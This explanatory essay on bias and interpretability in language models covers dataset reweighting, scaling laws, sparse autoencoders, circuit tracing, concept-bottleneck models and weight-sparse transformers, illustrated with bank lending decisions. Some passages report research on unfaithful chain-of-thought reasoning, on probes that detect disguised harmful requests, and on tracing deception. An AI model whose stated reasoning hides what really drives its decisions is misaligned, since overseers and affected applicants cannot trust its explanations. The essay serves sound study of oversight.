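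A developer could swap names too, and *It's All in the Name* proposes a way to do it. But the BERT result suggests that balancing one signal of a person's sex may leave others untouched, and real applications contain many, including occupations, hobbies and women's colleges. Swapping is also harder for other groups. English has pairs such as "actor" and "actress" for sex, but no list of word pairs would turn African American English into standard English, and swapping the names of religions would produce nonsense about their history. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about what swapping would do in a modern model.

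### Representative data and unbiased models

Balancing a corpus is difficult, but making it representative instead, as the AI Act requires of data for high-risk systems, would not guarantee an unbiased model. Shen and colleagues claim that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for one. They did not test this claim, but both parts of it are convincing.

A representative dataset is not enough, because it also represents past unfairness. Suppose a bank used to refuse 30% of women and 20% of men with the same finances. A representative sample of its files would teach a model to reproduce that gap. A representative dataset also contains few examples from small groups. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a minority, a set of 20,000 loan files contains about 20 from that group, which is probably too few for a model to learn to judge its members accurately.

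Nor is it necessary, because developers can correct for an unrepresentative dataset during training. Shen and colleagues mention giving more weight to examples from under-represented groups. Suppose women submit half of all applications but only 100 of a bank's 1,000 files. The usual weight for each file is

w = share wanted / share in the data

This gives 0.5/0.1 = 5 for women's files and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for men's. Women's files now count for half of the total, but the correction comes at a price. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted files that would be about as informative:

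(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 2,778 ≈ 360

The bank has lost almost two-thirds of the value of its data because so much now depends on 100 files. If those files record unfair refusals, the weights will amplify that unfairness.

The experiments on pretraining also support the second half of the claim. Tice and colleagues made their corpus less representative of what people write about AI, and the model made far fewer harmful choices. Li and colleagues got their least toxic output from a corpus with a far higher share of 4chan text than the web has. Karvonen and Marks reduced racial and sex gaps in hiring decisions without changing the corpus.

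Representativeness can matter even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding bias. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it makes the disease much more likely. A model trained on a corpus with almost no text by a group has little chance to learn that group's dialect or circumstances, and reweighting cannot add the missing text.

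## Whether the gains from scale cost interpretability

Collecting more text is one way to fill gaps in a corpus, and larger models trained on more text usually perform better. Many people assume that the price of this performance is a model nobody understands. That assumption combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Larger models are harder to explain than smaller ones.
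- Models that developers build to be explainable perform worse than ordinary ones.
- A model trained on varied data is harder to explain than one trained on a narrow subject.

If size is the obstacle to interpretability, a bank could buy a smaller model. If the obstacle is varied data, the bank could ask for a model trained mainly on financial text. If interpretable designs perform worse, it would have to decide how much performance to give up.

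### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the average cross-entropy loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

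A simpler scaling law uses only the amount of computing, C. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, found in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the lowest loss ordinary models reached was proportional to C^−0.060. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.060, or about 0.87. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.6, which would raise the typical probability of the correct next token from 5.0% to 7.3%. The next tenfold increase would lower the loss by less.

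Scaling laws explain why developers keep making models and corpora larger, but they contain no term for interpretability, and models with the same loss can work very differently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, compared circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out a task) in an ordinary model and in one where most parameters were zero. The two models had about the same loss, but the ordinary model's circuits were about 16 times as large for the same simple tasks. Researchers therefore have to measure how interpretability changes with scale rather than infer it from loss.

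### Reading a trained model

Most artificial neurons respond to many unrelated things, because a model represents each concept with many neurons and different concepts share neurons. This overlap, called superposition, makes it hard to explain a model by finding out what each neuron does.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to untangle the concepts. It takes a list of activations, x, and rewrites it as a combination of "features" from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at once. In the classic version, training minimises

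‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here x̂ is the reconstructed list, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using features. Suppose λ is 0.01 and every active feature has a strength of 1. A reconstruction with 5 features and a squared error of 0.2 has a total loss of 0.25. One with 50 features and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 0.6. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the reconstruction with 5 features even though it is less accurate. These methods therefore usually leave out part of the model's activity.

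Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but the label can miss exceptions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with a feature that responds to the names of US cities. If more specific features respond to New York and Los Angeles, the general feature may stop responding to those two, and the label "US cities" would then be wrong about the country's two largest cities.

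Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also wanted to show how features combine to produce an output. Their method has five steps:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately.
2. They replace those parts with the transcoder's features, which gives a more readable copy of the model.
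3. For a particular prompt, they add error terms to the copy so that its output matches the original exactly.
4. They calculate how strongly each feature pushes later features and the output, draw the result as a graph, and remove the least influential features. This typically cuts the number of items in the graph by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They suppress or amplify features in the original model, to check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

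When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, some features promoted answers of roughly the right size. Another feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. The model combined these rough rules to produce 95, instead of following the method children learn at school.

The team applied the method to a small research model as well as to Haiku. These are the results for the largest dictionary in each case:

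| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without the error terms, the readable copy of the small model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even when the outputs match, the copy may compute them differently. When the team changed a feature in both the original and the error-corrected copy, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers.

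The method also leaves out attention, the process by which a model selects which earlier tokens to draw on. When given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, if a bank gave a model the options "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", a graph might show only that the model had marked refusal as the right choice.

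Other researchers can check and improve the method. Anthropic has released free software for it, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Whether the features are useful

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers cannot directly check whether a sparse autoencoder's features are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes this as a critical problem. One alternative is to test whether the features help with a practical task.

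In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used these features to detect prompts from users who wanted to do harm. Working with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, they compared the features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one thing. The final test used new sources of prompts and new ways of disguising harmful requests.

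The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector using one feature could not learn the training examples. One using about 20 features learned them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

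The features did help the team notice accidental differences between its datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from looking for such flaws with simpler methods. Smith's team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), the team's leader, Nanda, described a broader move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards methods that researchers can test on practical safety problems.

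These results are evidence against one method of finding concepts, but weaker evidence that concepts can't be found at all, since a linear probe easily detected harmful intent. A probe shows only that activations contain information, such as an applicant's sex, and not that the model uses it to make a decision. Researchers can establish that only by changing the activations and checking whether the decision changes, as Karvonen and Marks did when they reduced gaps in hiring decisions. Their edit worked without a full account of how the model judged résumés.

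### Whether larger models are harder to explain

The circuit-tracing results seem to support the claim about size. Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the small model, even though its dictionary was three times as large. But the two models also differ in training and purpose, and the error fell in both as the team added features. A larger dictionary for Haiku might narrow the gap, but it would take more compute.

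*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understood single units in nine image-recognition models. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Units were no easier to understand in larger models or in models trained on more data, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. This is good evidence that scale does not automatically help interpretability, but weaker evidence that it does harm. The study examined only single units, which are hard to interpret in models of any size if concepts are spread over many of them.

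Size may also affect how well a model's stated reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning that language models wrote before answering, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. On most of the tasks they studied, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

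A fairly innocent explanation is that a more capable model may be able to answer an easy question without writing anything down, so its written steps are correct but unnecessary. The same model might still depend on written steps for a problem it cannot solve in one go. The effect for the bank is the same, because a reviewer who read the unnecessary steps would not learn what had determined the decision. The study also predates models trained specifically to reason, so its results may not hold for current models.

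Explaining a more capable model seems to take more features and more work, and existing methods leave more of it unexplained. But the number of parameters may not be the obstacle. When Gao's team made its models wider while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed, they predicted text better and had smaller circuits.

### Readable concepts in the last step

Instead of interpreting a finished model, a developer can design one to be readable. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. It first scores the input on concepts that people have named, then calculates the result from those scores alone. In the simplest version, the result is a weighted sum:

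y = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the score for concept i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a bank's model scores an application 0.9 for heavy debts, 0.5 for missed payments and 0.8 for steady income, with weights of 2, 1 and −1.5. The total is 1.8 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.1, and the bank refuses any application with a total above 1. With a debt score of 0.5 the total would be 0.3, so the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debts had been lower.

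Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters based on a similar idea. For its training text, the company built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". The model learned to detect these, along with about three times as many concepts that have no human label. At the last step, the score for each possible next token is a sum of three parts:

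score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

For example, the model generated cautionary advice in response to a question about putting all one's savings into a single stock. The concept "Risk and Danger" contributed most to that advice.

Named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the score on average. Because this figure includes the unnamed concepts, it does not show how much of an answer a person could interpret. The sum also explains only the last step, since ordinary, opaque layers determine how active the "Risk and Danger" concept is.

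*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts causing its decisions. The objection is partly wrong, because the scores that determine each token are sums of the concepts' contributions. But a concept may carry more information than its label suggests, which Guide Labs calls concept leakage and tries to limit during training. For example, if "Risk and Danger" were more active for women than for men with the same finances, an auditor would see a biased refusal attributed to risk.

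### What the concepts cost

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Guide Labs compared the model's average score on seven tests with those of other developers' base models.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing to train them, as well as different data and designs. The table therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

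Guide Labs made a fairer comparison by training small models with and without the concept module. It concludes that the module shifts the scaling law by a small, fixed amount, so the performance penalty does not grow with scale. The fits are too uncertain to establish this for large models. For models that generate text one token at a time, the fitted lowest possible loss is 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it. Adding a constraint should not make text more predictable, so 1.19 is probably too low. A likely cause of such distortions, according to the company, is that the concept module takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models. This makes those models unusually weak, so improvement with scale looks faster than it is.

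One of the company's design choices is more direct evidence of a tradeoff between interpretability and performance. The company tried removing the remainder, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but performance fell so much that the company kept it.

The company also found that its models became easier to interpret as it trained them with more compute, which counts against the claim that larger models are always harder to explain. Most of its measures track something the training rewarded, so some improvement was likely. One measure is more informative because training did not reward it directly. A language model rated how well the words each concept promotes match the concept's label, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5.

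A bank might hope to reduce bias in such a model by suppressing concepts related to a person's sex. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs suppresses the concepts behind a reply that gave instructions for explosives. No published test appears to have measured whether suppressing concepts makes Steerling's decisions about women and men more equal. Suppressing concepts related to sex would not help if the bias operated through a concept with a neutral label, such as risk.

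### Making the whole computation readable

Gao's team at OpenAI tried to make every step of a model's computation readable. They trained small models on Python code, and after each update they set all but the largest parameters to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

The team then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

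1. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head finds the token that the detector marked and copies the other neuron's value from it. That value determines which closing mark the model produces.

Across the tasks, the models still worked when the researchers disabled everything outside a circuit, and did much worse when they disabled only the circuit. Understanding a circuit also let the team predict mistakes. One circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and lead to the wrong closing bracket. Very long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

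Sparse models allow a far more complete explanation than circuit tracing does, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the strongest models. They also found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and interpreting each circuit by hand took them about a day.

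*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the approach further, reporting that a substantial fraction of the surviving parameters in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. Closing a quotation mark is still a much simpler task than judging a loan application, and the OpenAI experiments did not deal with social bias.

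The team also trained a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They suggest using this method on one important behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

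The claim that readable models perform worse is therefore true of language models so far, but the size of the penalty depends on how much of the computation people want to be able to read. Using named concepts in only the last step seems to carry a small penalty, while making the whole computation readable takes at least a hundred times as much computing. For a decision based on a table of past loans, the bank may be able to avoid both penalties by using a simple scorecard, as Rudin recommends.

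### Training models to give their real reasons

A cheaper approach leaves the model's design alone and trains it to give more faithful explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with models that classify text, for example by whether its sentiment is positive or negative. They first measured how much each word mattered:

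influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text with the word hidden)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.40 when "hate" is hidden. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55. The researchers trained each model to name its most influential word, or to rewrite the text by hiding or replacing that word. To test an explanation, they made the edit it indicated and counted the explanation as faithful if the model's answer changed.

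Training raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of 18 comparisons and did not significantly change accuracy on a classification task. On sentiment, when the smaller model had to name one word, the share of faithful answers rose from 12% to 30%. Many answers do not depend on any single word, and even the words that the researchers had selected as most influential passed the test only 34% of the time, so 30% is a better result than it seems.

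The experiment covered models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and size had no consistent effect. Before training, the larger model was more faithful in five of nine comparisons and less faithful in four.

Longer explanations are harder to train. Cheah and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning taught their models to detect whether an inserted phrase had changed an answer, but not to mention the phrase when explaining the answer. Reinforcement learning taught them to mention it and made their explanations shorter. The team did not measure whether the models became worse at the tasks. It also judged influence by the decisions each model had made before training, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in those decisions. Faithful explanations may thus require little loss of performance, but the evidence comes from small models and simple questions.

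### Whether varied data makes explanation harder

A large, varied corpus makes it harder to trace an output to particular documents. It is much less certain whether variety also makes a model's internal steps harder to follow.

Gao's most readable circuits come from models trained only on Python code, but the team did not train matching models on general text. Zimmermann's study found that larger image collections made no difference to interpretability, although a larger collection is not necessarily more varied. One result even suggests that more varied data can help, since adding 4chan posts to a filtered corpus made toxicity easier to suppress.

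Circuit tracing gives some reason to think that asking a narrow question helps interpretability more than training on a narrow corpus. Ameisen's team found most connections between Haiku's features hard to understand when they considered all kinds of text together. When they looked only at features active during addition, most of the connections made sense, even though Haiku's training data had not changed. A bank could similarly try to explain how a general-purpose model sorts loan applications without explaining how it writes poetry.

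Responses to unusual inputs remain hard to explain. When the team gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, error terms dominated the part of the graph that dealt with the request, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The transcoder's training data probably contained too little text of that kind. A model's response to an application written in an uncommon dialect might be harder to explain for the same reason, although no one has tested this.

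To test the claim properly, researchers would train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one from a narrow corpus and one from a varied one, then compare the circuits each model uses for tasks both can do. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim remains unproven for mechanism explanations.

### Using capable models as interpreters

More capable models may be harder to explain, but they can also help explain models. Guide Labs trained software to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts, far more than people could read. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to score how clear their features were. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model in their search for undisclosed biases.

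Automatic labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. When Ameisen's team labelled addition features by reading examples, they sometimes labelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one that detects sums ending in 5. They found the mistakes because they could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A language model shown the same examples could make the same mistake, and nobody could check a label about loan applications this way, because it's impossible to list every possible application.

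Average scores can also mislead. Suppose 99 features are clear but rarely active, and one is incomprehensible but active on almost every token. The average score would be high, but part of nearly every output would remain unexplained. Smith and colleagues therefore give more weight to features that are active more often.

Gao's team expects that people will need automated help to understand complex behaviour in capable models, because the circuits would be enormous. They also acknowledge that some of what these models do may have no simple description for even a better interpreter to find. A bank that used one model to explain another could at least test the explanations by suppressing the features said to cause refusals and checking whether the refusals changed.
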